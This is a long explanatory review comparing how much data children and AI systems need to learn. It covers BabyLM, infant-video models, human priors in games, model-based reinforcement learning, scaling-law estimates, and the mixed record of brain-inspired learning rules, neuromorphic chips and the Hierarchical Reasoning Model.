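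Progress was slow. In the 100-million-word division, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 of the organisers' best baseline, which was based on the previous year's winner. In the smaller division, the best entry beat the baselines by one point. The most successful teams changed the network's design or what it was trained to predict. Many others tried training the model on easier text first, as one might with a child, but this helped less.

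The models look much closer to people on grammar alone. A standard test called BLiMP gives a model two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from several years. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%.

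GPT-BERT's error rate fell from 19% to 14% with ten times as much text. If it kept falling at that rate, the model would reach 90% accuracy after a little over a billion words. By age five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do, so the gap on this test would be about 25-fold instead of 250,000-fold. Two results are a weak basis for a forecast, but they suggest that grammar is not the main reason developers need trillions of tokens. Much of that text probably teaches knowledge and reasoning, which BLiMP does not test.

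The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about most. Noam Chomsky claimed that children hear too few examples of some rules to learn them without innate constraints. For instance, children turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who is tall happy?" rather than moving the first "is" to the front. Bazin and colleagues report that a model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such constructions, where guessing would score 50%. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not improve this. The models are also trained on the same text several times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

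Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, so using text that resembled what children hear made little difference. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models and children probably compute differently. Wilcox (2025) was more positive about the first BabyLM competition, which showed that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that is plausible for people.

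For general intelligence, the models' biggest weakness may be that they cannot learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the competition's entries this way, but found that 100 million words were not enough for the ability to develop reliably. Earlier research found that the circuits this ability relies on form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The competition's 2026 edition adds Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*), so it should show whether these findings extend beyond English.

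### Models trained on infants' head-camera video

Children connect words with what they see, and researchers have tried to teach models to do the same using recordings from cameras worn on infants' heads. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from one child, and it learned to match some words with objects. For *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), Lin, Rust and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from many children. The better one scored 53.6% on a test of vocabulary and grammar in which guessing would score 50%.

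The same type of model scored 66.5% when the team trained it on a similar amount of ordinary captioned photographs. A caption describes its picture, whereas a parent may be talking about lunch while the child looks at a shoe. The team found that speech in the infant recordings matched video from the same moment hardly any better than video from a random other moment.

To test whether this mismatch was the problem, they attached captions to the wrong photographs. Accuracy fell to 61.2% when three quarters of the captions were wrong, and to 48.8% when all of them were. Matching therefore matters, but a model can still learn from captions that are mostly wrong, so infant video must be difficult in other ways too. Speech often refers to something that has just happened or is about to happen, and a child can follow a parent's gaze or pointing finger. The recordings also amount to only about three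 months of waking life, so the models had less experience than a typical toddler.

The results are far better when the model does not have to learn words. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on almost the same video. The network receives one complete frame and a random 10% of another, taken up to 0.45 seconds later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the visible patches of the second mainly show how those things moved.

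The researchers then get answers from the trained network by changing its input. To find the edges of a cup, they shift one small patch of it and see which other parts of the picture the network predicts will move. The network identified which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy and scored close to 100% on most tests of how objects push and support one another. It rivalled some systems trained on large sets of labelled images at separating objects. It did about as well when trained on only 132 hours of video from a single child, even when it went through the clips just once, in roughly the order the child had lived them.

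V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, did much worse on the physics test when the researchers trained it on the infant video instead of its usual data. Their own network also became much worse when they hid equal parts of both frames from it. Changing the learning task therefore made a large difference with the same data, which supports the view that better algorithms can reduce the need for data. But the network does not learn the names or categories of objects, and the tests did not cover whether it represents a hidden object as still existing, which would require memory of more than two frames. The researchers also designed the procedures for getting answers out of the network, whereas a child has to get these from evolution or learn them.

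### Knowledge from earlier experience

An adult learning a new skill brings a lifetime of knowledge to it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge matters, using a simple game in which the player collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and monsters. They changed the pictures to make the game look unfamiliar but kept the rules and layout the same. A new group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

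| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Real objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

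In the hardest version of the game, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Many others gave up, so the average time of 20 minutes may leave out the people who struggled most. Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, they went straight to a princess and missed the hidden rewards, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

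The team ran a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game to check that the altered pictures were not simply harder to see. The program needed about 4 million actions with the original pictures and roughly the same number in most altered versions, because it had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders that the changes could make useless. It learned more slowly only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns alike.

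People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, while the program needed about 1,300 times as many. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, the program would still need about 120 times as many actions as they would. Prior knowledge of what things look like therefore explains much of the gap, but not all. Some of the rest comes from knowledge people still had with the cues hidden, such as that things fall and that games have goals. The program also dates from 2017, and newer ones learn from much less experience.

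Machines learn faster with prior knowledge too. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues gave a program built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned simple Atari-style games almost as quickly as people. That program did not use deep learning, but trained language models, which do, can also pick up a new notation from one example. Astra learned most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person. Prior knowledge is therefore a good explanation of why a teenager learns to drive in 30 hours, but it doesn't explain how children acquire that knowledge from so little language.

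### What evolution can pass on

Some of that knowledge might come from evolution, although Byrnes's comparison of DNA with synapses showed that the genome has limited room for it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He argued in 2019 that animals still rely heavily on innate abilities, since a colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt. He concluded that genes must contain compact rules for building the brain.

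A compact rule can still set a huge number of connections. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron and the genome uses one byte to describe how readily each type connects to each other type. These descriptions would take a million bytes, a little over a tenth of a percent of human DNA, and could guide the growth of trillions of synapses. But this code could not store a list of facts, because every neuron of the same type gets the same instructions.

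Evolution is therefore a good explanation for a brain layout, a few instincts, built-in rewards or an efficient way of learning, but not for detailed knowledge of a particular language. Aw and colleagues suggest that brains might inherit something like their network's design and its procedures for finding edges and judging depth, and learn the rest from experience. In that case, the inherited parts would fit in a small genome.

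Even if the brain's learning method is as simple as Byrnes infers from the genome, it is unclear which part of it matters. The LessWrong essay argues that it is probably not the rule for adjusting individual connections, because biologically based alternatives have not yet matched backpropagation on large models. Researchers have also spent years looking for better ways to use backpropagation's gradients and have found only modest improvements.

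### Practice in imagination

Byrnes thinks the brain relies on model-based reinforcement learning, which learns more from each real experience by adding imagined practice. Two recent programs show how much data this can save.

EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, learns to play Atari games from 100,000 actions each, about two hours of play. It predicts the results of possible moves before choosing one, and it re-examines old experience as its understanding improves. Researchers rate each game with

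$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

so that 1 means human level. Over 26 games, the program's mean was 2.43 and its median 1.29. Its developers claim superhuman performance, but a few very high scores raise the mean. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. In Demon Attack it scored about 23,000 to the human's 2,000, while in Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before finding a reward, it scored 100 to about 70,000.

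Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned to predict what happens in the building game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then practised inside its own predictions and became the first program to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of steps. Dreamer 4 did substantially better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements.

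This is a large improvement on AlphaStar's thousands of years, although 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time work. Both programs learned about a single, limited world at a time. Language models do not train this way, because nobody has built a general world model good enough for them to practise in. People may gain further efficiency by planning in large steps, such as "go to the airport", without imagining each movement. Few of today's programs can do that.

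### Choosing what to learn from

Children decide where to look and what to ask, whereas a language model in its main training reads whatever its developers provide. In theory, a learner that chooses its own data could need far less of it. Suppose a learner must find the temperature at which a material melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it can choose each temperature to test, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs about 10 tests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With temperatures picked at random, it would need around a thousand.

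Real children experiment much less efficiently than this. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* acknowledges that choosing one's data could in principle account for the whole gap, but finds the experiences children choose unimpressive. Aw and colleagues' network also learned a good deal passively from one child's video recordings. However, the child had chosen where to turn her head, so the video may already have included some of the benefit of choosing.

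BabyLM has tried a limited form of interaction, in which a small model writes text and a larger one corrects or scores it. The best entry of this kind averaged 54.4 in 2025, well below the 63.0 of the best model trained only on existing text. But getting scores on stories is a poor substitute for looking for what one does not know. Reinforcement learning comes closer, because a model learns from feedback on its own attempts and mistakes. People's ability to choose what they learn from is a plausible partial explanation for why they need less data, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

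### Whether the brain's size explains it

Larger networks usually need less data to reach a given level of performance. The LessWrong essay puts the number of synapses in the brain at about 150 trillion and suggests that this size helps explain why people learn from so few words. The scaling law, with the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, can be used to check this. The table gives the predicted loss for a small model and a brain-sized one, each trained on 130 million tokens, or about 100 million words.

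| Part of the loss | 1 billion parameters | 150 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable, E | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Limited size, A/N^α | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Limited data, B/D^β | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Total | 4.42 | 4.07 |

Making the model 150,000 times larger removes nearly all the loss due to size but none of the loss due to data. To reach the small model's loss of 4.42, the large one would need

$$D = \left(\frac{2085.43}{4.42 - 1.82 - 0.01}\right)^{1/0.3658} \approx 87 \text{ million tokens}$$

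That is still two thirds of the original amount. Increasing a model's size helps more when data is plentiful. Expanding a model from 1.6 trillion to 150 trillion parameters would reduce the data it needs about sixfold, from 33 trillion tokens to 5.5 trillion. Even that is more than 40,000 times what a child hears.

The formula may be badly wrong this far outside its range. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with at most 16 billion parameters and at least 5 billion tokens. This calculation assumes a model more than 9,000 times larger than the largest of those, and nearly 40 times less data than the smallest amount. The formula also adds the penalties for size and data separately, which assumes that a large network learns no more from each sentence than a small one. If large networks can learn more from scarce data, especially with repeated practice, the true saving could be much greater.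 But they might instead memorise so little text and do worse. A synapse may also not be equivalent to a parameter, and a brain does not learn by the method used to train these models.

Model size is a better explanation for self-driving cars, whose software has to run on a small onboard computer. The memory in Tesla's current hardware can hold at most roughly 32 billion parameters, so no amount of driving data could remove the loss that comes from a small model. That would help explain why driving programs need so many miles, but not why language models, which run in data centres, need so much data.

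### Does the gap dissolve?

The LessWrong essay argues that two factors account for most of the gap between how much data people and machines need. First, the most extreme comparisons are between experienced people and programs that start from nothing, or between children who can see and touch and models that only read. Second, developers have had little reason to save data, since new text was usually cheaper than the computation needed to learn more from old text. According to the essay, world models, better rewards, replayed experience and synthetic data could close most of the remaining gap.

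The essay also argues that most of these methods replace data with computation. A program that simulates a thousand attempts for every real one has to compute all thousand. On this view, sample efficiency is no reason to expect that a gaming computer could train a general intelligence, or to think, as Bouchard does, that deep learning lacks something fundamental. The essay estimates that training one would probably need at least 1,000 times the capacity of the best gaming computer.

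Byrnes replied in the comments that replay is not new data. He had made the same argument about AlphaZero, which learned from 40 million games against itself. Even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, he would still count all 40 million when comparing it with a person. People imagine and remember during the same lifetime in which they see and hear, and usually pay less attention to the world while they do, so imagined practice does not give them thousands of extra years.

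This is a strong objection to using EfficientZero V2 or Dreamer 4 as evidence that machines already learn like people. One commenter suggested that brains might practise much faster than real time without the person noticing, which would weaken the objection. Rats do replay the brain activity from a recent run through a maze in a fraction of the time the run took. But a speed-up of ten or twenty times would still leave a lifetime of practice far short of AlphaStar's 13,300 years, and Byrnes thinks a much larger hidden speed-up is implausible.

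In his second reply, he agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's entire training data. But he says that no known algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and on videos and text, and then learn to drive from 30 hours in real cars. He thinks somebody would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

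The essay's author answered that such a system might be too big for a car's computer, and conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means two years of continuous driving, it is almost 600 times as much as the teenager gets. Given the concession about missing ideas, the two disagree less than the essay's conclusion suggests. Both expect model-based reinforcement learning to matter, and they disagree mainly about how much the missing method differs from today's and how much computation it will take.

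The evidence from infant video partly supports each of them. Aw and colleagues got much more out of the same recordings by changing what the network had to predict, without using a larger network or thousands of years of imagined practice. That counts against the claim that saving data always requires far more computation, and the essay gives an example of a method that saves both. But the gain came from an ordinary neural network trained by gradient descent, which fits the essay's view that the missing ideas will look familiar.

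### Experiments that would separate the two views

One useful experiment would be to keep the data fixed at a child's 100 million words and make the network much larger. Training a network with 150 trillion parameters on ten passes through those words would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Its parameters alone would need about 300 terabytes of memory at two bytes each, but even a trillion-parameter version would be informative. Computation could replace data, as the essay claims, if performance kept rising with size and practice. If performance levelled off early, as the scaling law predicts, the brain's advantage would have to come from something else.

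Lin and colleagues have set up another test by inviting researchers to train models on the infant recordings alone. If someone closed a meaningful part of the gap between such a model and those trained on web data, they would take that as evidence that the main obstacle is the algorithm. Success on a gaming computer would favour Byrnes, while success that required a data centre to rehearse each hour of video thousands of times would favour the essay.

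Researchers could also test a current reinforcement learning program on the game from Dubey and colleagues with every visual cue hidden, which makes human knowledge least useful. If people still learned from far fewer actions than the program, knowing what keys and ladders look like could not be the reason. A fair comparison would give the program the knowledge that people keep, such as how gravity and the arrow keys work, and would count its simulated attempts as well as its real ones.

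The most convincing demonstration would be the one Byrnes describes, in which a general learner that had never practised driving became competent after 30 hours of it. The learner could run in a data centre and control the car remotely on a closed track, so the size of the car's computer would not matter. Measuring the computation used in its earlier training would then show whether such learning takes as little computation as Byrnes expects.

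## Whether copying biological mechanisms has improved AI

If the brain has a better learning method than today's networks, copying parts of it might improve them. Researchers have tried this for more than 40 years. The fairest test of whether it works is a controlled comparison between two systems that have the same data, size and tuning and differ only in the mechanism taken from biology. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a brain-inspired system does well because of that mechanism or because of some other part.

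### What deep learning took from neuroscience

Convolution has the clearest biological origin. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at one angle in one small part of the view, while others respond to that edge over a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a pattern-recognition network that imitated both types. His network and its successors also use the same weights at every position in the image, which a brain cannot do because each neuron has its own synapses. With shared weights, a filter that looks at 3 by 3 pixels has to learn only nine weights for a 32 by 32 image, instead of the 9,216 it would need if each position had its own.

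In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared convolutional networks with transformers, which have very few built-in assumptions about images. The convolutional networks performed better when both types were first trained on about a million images, but the transformers did better after training on 300 million. Convolution, a structure borrowed from biological vision, therefore reduces the amount of data a network needs, but a developer with enough data can do without it.

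The reward prediction error δ that Byrnes uses to explain motivation comes from temporal difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988 and which grew out of psychologists' theories of how animals learn to expect food. Computer scientists therefore had the formula before neuroscientists found something like it in Schultz's dopamine recordings from monkeys.

Experience replay, in which a program stores past moves and trains on them again, also came from engineering. Long-Ji Lin described it in 1992, two years before the best-known report that sleeping rats repeat the brain activity of their earlier runs. DeepMind cited the hippocampus when it used replay in DQN, its 2015 Atari program. In DeepMind's tests, DQN scored 317 points in Breakout with replay and 10 without it. The usual explanation is that a network learns badly from a long series of nearly identical frames, and replay mixes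 them up. Rats often replay a run in order, whereas DQN picked its memories at random, so the benefit did not depend on copying the biology closely.

### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

Backpropagation, which trains nearly all of these networks, is much harder to find in a brain. It gives each layer l an error signal δ:

$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\right)\odot f'(a_l)$$

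W is the table of weights from layer l to the next, and ⊤ means the error passes through it in reverse. The last factor measures how strongly each unit responds to a small change in its total input a, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) lists three reasons to doubt that neurons learn by backpropagation. First, the error has to return through the same weights that carried the signal forward, but a synapse mainly works in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. This is called the weight transport problem. Second, backpropagation needs an error for the whole network that travels back through every layer. Third, it separates the forward and backward passes in time, while a brain has no obvious moment when it stops perceiving to correct itself.

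### Two local rules on a small network

A local rule changes each synapse using mainly information available at that synapse. Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y, joined by two weights. If x = 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 0.5, then h = 2 and y = 1. If the right answer is 2, the output error is 1. Backpropagation changes the second weight in proportion to the error times h, which is 1 × 2 = 2. It changes the first in proportion to the error times the second weight times x, which is 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the change at the first synapse depends on the weight of another synapse.

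Predictive coding gives each unit a value neuron, which holds its current activity, and an error neuron, which holds the difference between that activity and what the layer before predicted. The network adjusts its activity to reduce an energy made up of the squared errors:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\varepsilon_1^2 + \varepsilon_2^2\right),\qquad \varepsilon_1 = h - 2x,\qquad \varepsilon_2 = y - 0.5h$$

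1. **Predict.** The input arrives, h settles at 2 and y at 1, and both errors are zero.
2. **Show the answer.** The trainer fixes y at 2, so the second error becomes 1.
3. **Settle.** The second error pushes h up, while the first error pulls it back towards its prediction. They balance at h = 2.4, where the first error is 0.4 and the second is 0.8.
4. **Learn.** Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. That gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the first weight and 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 for the second.

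The corrections are close to backpropagation's 0.5 and 2, although the method never separately calculates how much the first weight contributed to the error. They get even closer in a variant called equilibrium propagation, where the trainer nudges the output only slightly towards the answer and scales up the result. This variant does not solve the weight transport problem, because in step 3 the error still reaches h through a backward connection with the same strength as the forward one, 0.5.

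Direct feedback alignment avoids that requirement. It sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through fixed random weights B:

$$\delta_l = \left(B_l\,\delta_{output}\right)\odot f'(a_l)$$

With B = 0.3, the correction for the first weight in the example is 0.3 instead of 0.5. With B = −0.3, the weight would at first move the wrong way. The method can still work in larger networks because the later forward weights tend to become roughly aligned with the random feedback. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the broadcast error to the chemicals that influence many synapses at once.

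### How far local rules have scaled

Predictive coding has long had trouble training deep networks. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) reports that it does worse beyond about seven layers because the errors concentrate near the output and hardly reach the early layers. A 2025 thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, reports training networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports performance close to that of backpropagation with 15 hidden layers on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures.

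*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reported the first result on the full ImageNet set, which has 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. The network had 10 layers and, going by their sizes, roughly 63 million parameters. Its first guess was right 1.5 percentage points less often than that of the same network trained by backpropagation. Training took 18 days on one graphics chip, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. A variant that settles only once per picture took 10 days and was another 0.9 points less accurate. The team thinks better-optimised code would be faster, but the network would still have to settle repeatedly for every batch of pictures.

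Direct feedback alignment loses far more accuracy in deep networks. Lin, Fan and colleagues tested it on a 32-layer network with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. They then replaced the random feedback with a small helper network at each layer, which learns to predict the final answer. This recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, but the helpers learn by gradient descent, so the improved version is less like a brain.

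A looser form of local learning has gone much further in language models. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided 24-layer transformers into two or four modules and let no error signal pass between them. Each module learns by predicting the next token itself, using a recent copy of the weights that turn the last module's activity into a prediction. This copy gives the module some information about what the later layers have learned. The largest model had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens. But backpropagation still runs through the six or 12 layers inside each module, and the aim was to train models more efficiently, not to explain the brain.

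The table gives accuracy for matched networks. The language score is an average over six tests.

| Learning rule | Network | Test | Local rule | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding | 10 layers | ImageNet, first guess | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 32 layers | CIFAR-100 | 15.2% | 68.0% |
| Alignment with helper networks | 32 layers | CIFAR-100 | 50.5% | 68.0% |
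| Local learning, two modules | 2 billion parameters | language | 45.8% | 46.1% |
| Local learning, four modules | 2 billion parameters | language | 45.3% | 46.1% |

Local learning rules have scaled best where they stay closest to backpropagation. Predictive coding nearly reproduces its corrections, and Yin and colleagues use backpropagation within each module. Random feedback, which departs from backpropagation, falls furthest behind. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) likewise find in their survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, that the largest demonstrations all use backpropagation or methods derived from it or close to it. The ways networks compute have diversified far more than the ways they learn.

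Strictly local learning on language is still at an early stage. Salvatori and Forasassi trained a transformer with 8.7 million parameters by predictive coding. On Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 110.8, slightly better than the 112.6 of the same network trained with exact gradients. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. They did not compare their network with an ordinary transformer, and it is less than a two-hundredth the size of Yin and colleagues' largest.

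Many announcements lack even this kind of comparison. In 2024, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory presented Kyle Daruwalla's brain-based learning rule as a way to make AI more efficient, but its press release included no figures for accuracy or energy use.

### Why spikes and nearby memory could save energy

Neuromorphic chips copy how the brain sends signals and stores information, and their supporters mainly promise lower energy use. Part of the saving comes from putting memory beside the processor. A synapse stores its strength where it acts, but a conventional computer keeps many of its numbers in separate memory chips. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated that fetching one 32-bit number from such a chip took about 640 trillionths of a joule, compared with about 5 from a small memory next to the processor. Multiplying two such numbers took about 4. A graphics chip can reduce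 the energy used for fetching by processing inputs in batches, so that it fetches each weight once for the whole batch.

The other saving comes from computing only when an input fires. Suppose 1,000 inputs each connect to 1,000 units. An ordinary network performs a million multiplications and a million additions to update the units. In a spiking network where 5% of the inputs fire in each time step, only 50,000 connections carry a signal. Because a spike is either present or absent, the chip can add each connection's weight without multiplying. But spikes carry little information, and a network may need many time steps to reach an answer. After 20 steps at this rate, it has performed as many additions as the ordinary network and saves only the multiplications.

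Spiking networks are also awkward to train, and the ones that scale do not learn the way a brain does. A neuron that either fires or stays silent has no useful slope for backpropagation to follow. Al Mubasher and Awad note that the spiking networks that scale use a surrogate gradient, which treats the jump between silence and firing as a smooth curve during training.

### What neuromorphic chips have achieved

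The best results for Intel's Loihi 2 chip come from small tasks with one input at a time. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) describes spiking networks that were trained on graphics chips to recognise spoken words and then moved to Loihi 2, with hardly any change in accuracy. Loihi 2 was up to ten times as fast as a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and used 200 times less energy. However, running the Jetson on large batches cut its energy per recording by up to 20 times, though results took longer to arrive. If the 200-fold figure refers to single recordings, Loihi 2's energy advantage over the best batch would be nearer tenfold.

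*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) found a less clear advantage for Loihi 2. The task was to describe an image with as few features as possible by having model neurons compete, which should suit a neuromorphic chip. Loihi 2 used substantially less dynamic energy (which excludes the power a chip draws when idle), but the graphics chip was generally faster, often by a large margin.

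The two kinds of hardware are difficult to measure in the same way. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) warns that its power figure for Loihi 2 covers only that chip, while its figure for the Nvidia board includes other components. The paper also compares training methods. Its own method, which converts a conventional network, reached 0.62 in mean average precision, a measure usually used for object detection. Intel's method for training spiking networks reached 0.37 and took 13 times as long.

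Larger machines have shown that they can hold many artificial neurons more than that they can perform useful tasks well. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. At full power, it uses nearly 10,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain. Intel claimed over 15 trillion operations per second per watt, but measured this on a network that received random noise, so the test didn't show whether the machine could be as efficient while producing accurate results. Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues ran a small language model in 2023 on SpiNNaker 2, a chip designed in Dresden and Manchester. The model matched an LSTM, a type of network that transformers have largely replaced, and the chip used less energy than conventional hardware when handling one input at a time.

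IBM's NorthPole chip keeps all of a network's weights in memory beside its processors, but runs ordinary, non-spiking networks. In 2023 IBM reported that the chip recognised images with 25 times the energy efficiency of a graphics chip made with similar manufacturing technology. This suggests that much of the efficiency gain does not require spikes, and that placing memory beside processors may be the more useful idea to take from the brain.

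### Spiking language models

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a 370-million-parameter language model redesigned to avoid the large multiplications that transformers depend on. Storing the model's weights less precisely did not reduce its accuracy. The paper reports up to three times the speed and half the energy use of a transformer on a small Nvidia computer, but these figures are estimates from a preliminary implementation in which each chip held one of the model's 24 blocks.

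*SpikingBrain* (2025) presented the largest spiking language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The developers made them by converting existing transformers and training them further, and the smaller model kept about 90% of the original's performance. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes the next version, reports that the smaller model began its answers more than 100 times sooner on inputs of 4 million tokens and could reduce energy use more than 40-fold.

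The speed probably has little to do with spikes. In standard attention, the amount of computation grows with the square of the input's length. The model replaces this with a form in which computation grows in proportion to the length, as many models without spikes do. The 40-fold energy saving is a theoretical figure that compares the arithmetic of spikes with that of ordinary 16-bit multiplications, whereas the models ran on conventional graphics chips. A convincing test would run the converted model on a neuromorphic chip and compare its total energy use with that of the original transformer at the same accuracy.

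### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which became the best-known recent example of a brain-inspired network design. It had only 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples per task. Its developers pointed out that the brain processes information at several levels and that some regions have slower rhythms than others. They gave the model a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed computation. The fast module updates several times, the slow module then updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats. An outer loop runs the whole process again from the resulting state, so that the model can improve its answer before it halts.

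Sapient reported 40.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's tests, ahead of the 34.5% scored by OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. ARC Prize checked the model in August and measured 32% on puzzles it had not published, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. That was still impressive for such a small network. ARC Prize then changed one part at a time to find out what produced the score:

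- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five points.
- Adding a single round of refinement in the outer loop raised the score by 13 points. Eight passes gave about twice the score of one.
- Training only on the worked examples that came with the test puzzles still gave 31%, compared with 41% when the model also trained on other puzzles. Most of its ability therefore came from fitting those particular puzzles.
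- Training on altered copies of each puzzle, for example with the colours swapped, was important, but 300 copies worked nearly as well as 1,000.

The hierarchy, the main feature said to be inspired by the brain, therefore contributed little. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also notes that, according to later analyses, the repeated computation mattered more than the hierarchy. Improving an answer by repeating a calculation is a much older idea from mathematics, and the best ARC entries of 2025 used it without copying the brain, although the brain also has many loops. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found some form of refinement in every leading system, including the contest winner, which scored 24%, and a combination of three commercial language models, which scored 72.9% on the public leaderboard.

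A simpler successor to Sapient's model did better. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung replaced the two modules with one network of 7 million parameters and dropped the biological argument. ARC Prize measured her Tiny Recursive Model at 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The model also solved 87.4% of hard Sudoku puzzles. This fell to 82.4% when she used two separate networks, and to 56.5% when she instead restored a shortcut from Sapient's model that sends errors back through only the last step of computation. Sapient had defended that shortcut partly because it seemed closer to how the cortex learns.

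Salvatori and Forasassi have since combined this outer loop with predictive coding. They join the last layer of a small network to its first, so the network can keep computing for as long as a problem requires. On a different set of Sudoku puzzles, a version with the outer loop solved 85.7% in a single attempt, while a version ten times larger without the loop solved 68.2%. Trying 1,024 versions of each board with the digits relabelled raised these figures to 99.3% and 97.2%. The developers reported these results themselves, but ARC Prize also found that the outer loop was the part that mattered.

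### Whether hardware explains the record

One explanation for these mixed results is that biological learning rules work around constraints that computers don't have. A graphics chip can use the same stored weights to pass signals forward and errors backward, and can deliver an exact error to every layer, so replacing this method with a biological rule brings little benefit.

The Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, offers a test of whether copying biology improves AI. It trains each layer of a network separately to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. Supporters expected it to save memory, since a layer does not have to store its activity until an error signal returns. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) introduces an improved version and compares it with backpropagation on a graphics chip with 8 gigabytes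 of memory. Backpropagation with a standard memory-saving technique used 4.2 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second, while the improved Forward-Forward version used 7.9 gigabytes and processed 138.

The usual reply is that researchers chose the hardware to suit backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad call this the "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds because it fits the available chips. Graphics chips are good at multiplying large, full tables of numbers and poor at scattered local updates. Yin and colleagues' results partly support this reply. When a model is spread across several chips, backpropagation makes each chip wait for errors from the next, a problem a little like the brain's. In that setting, local learning processed up to 1.44 times as many tokens per second as backpropagation.

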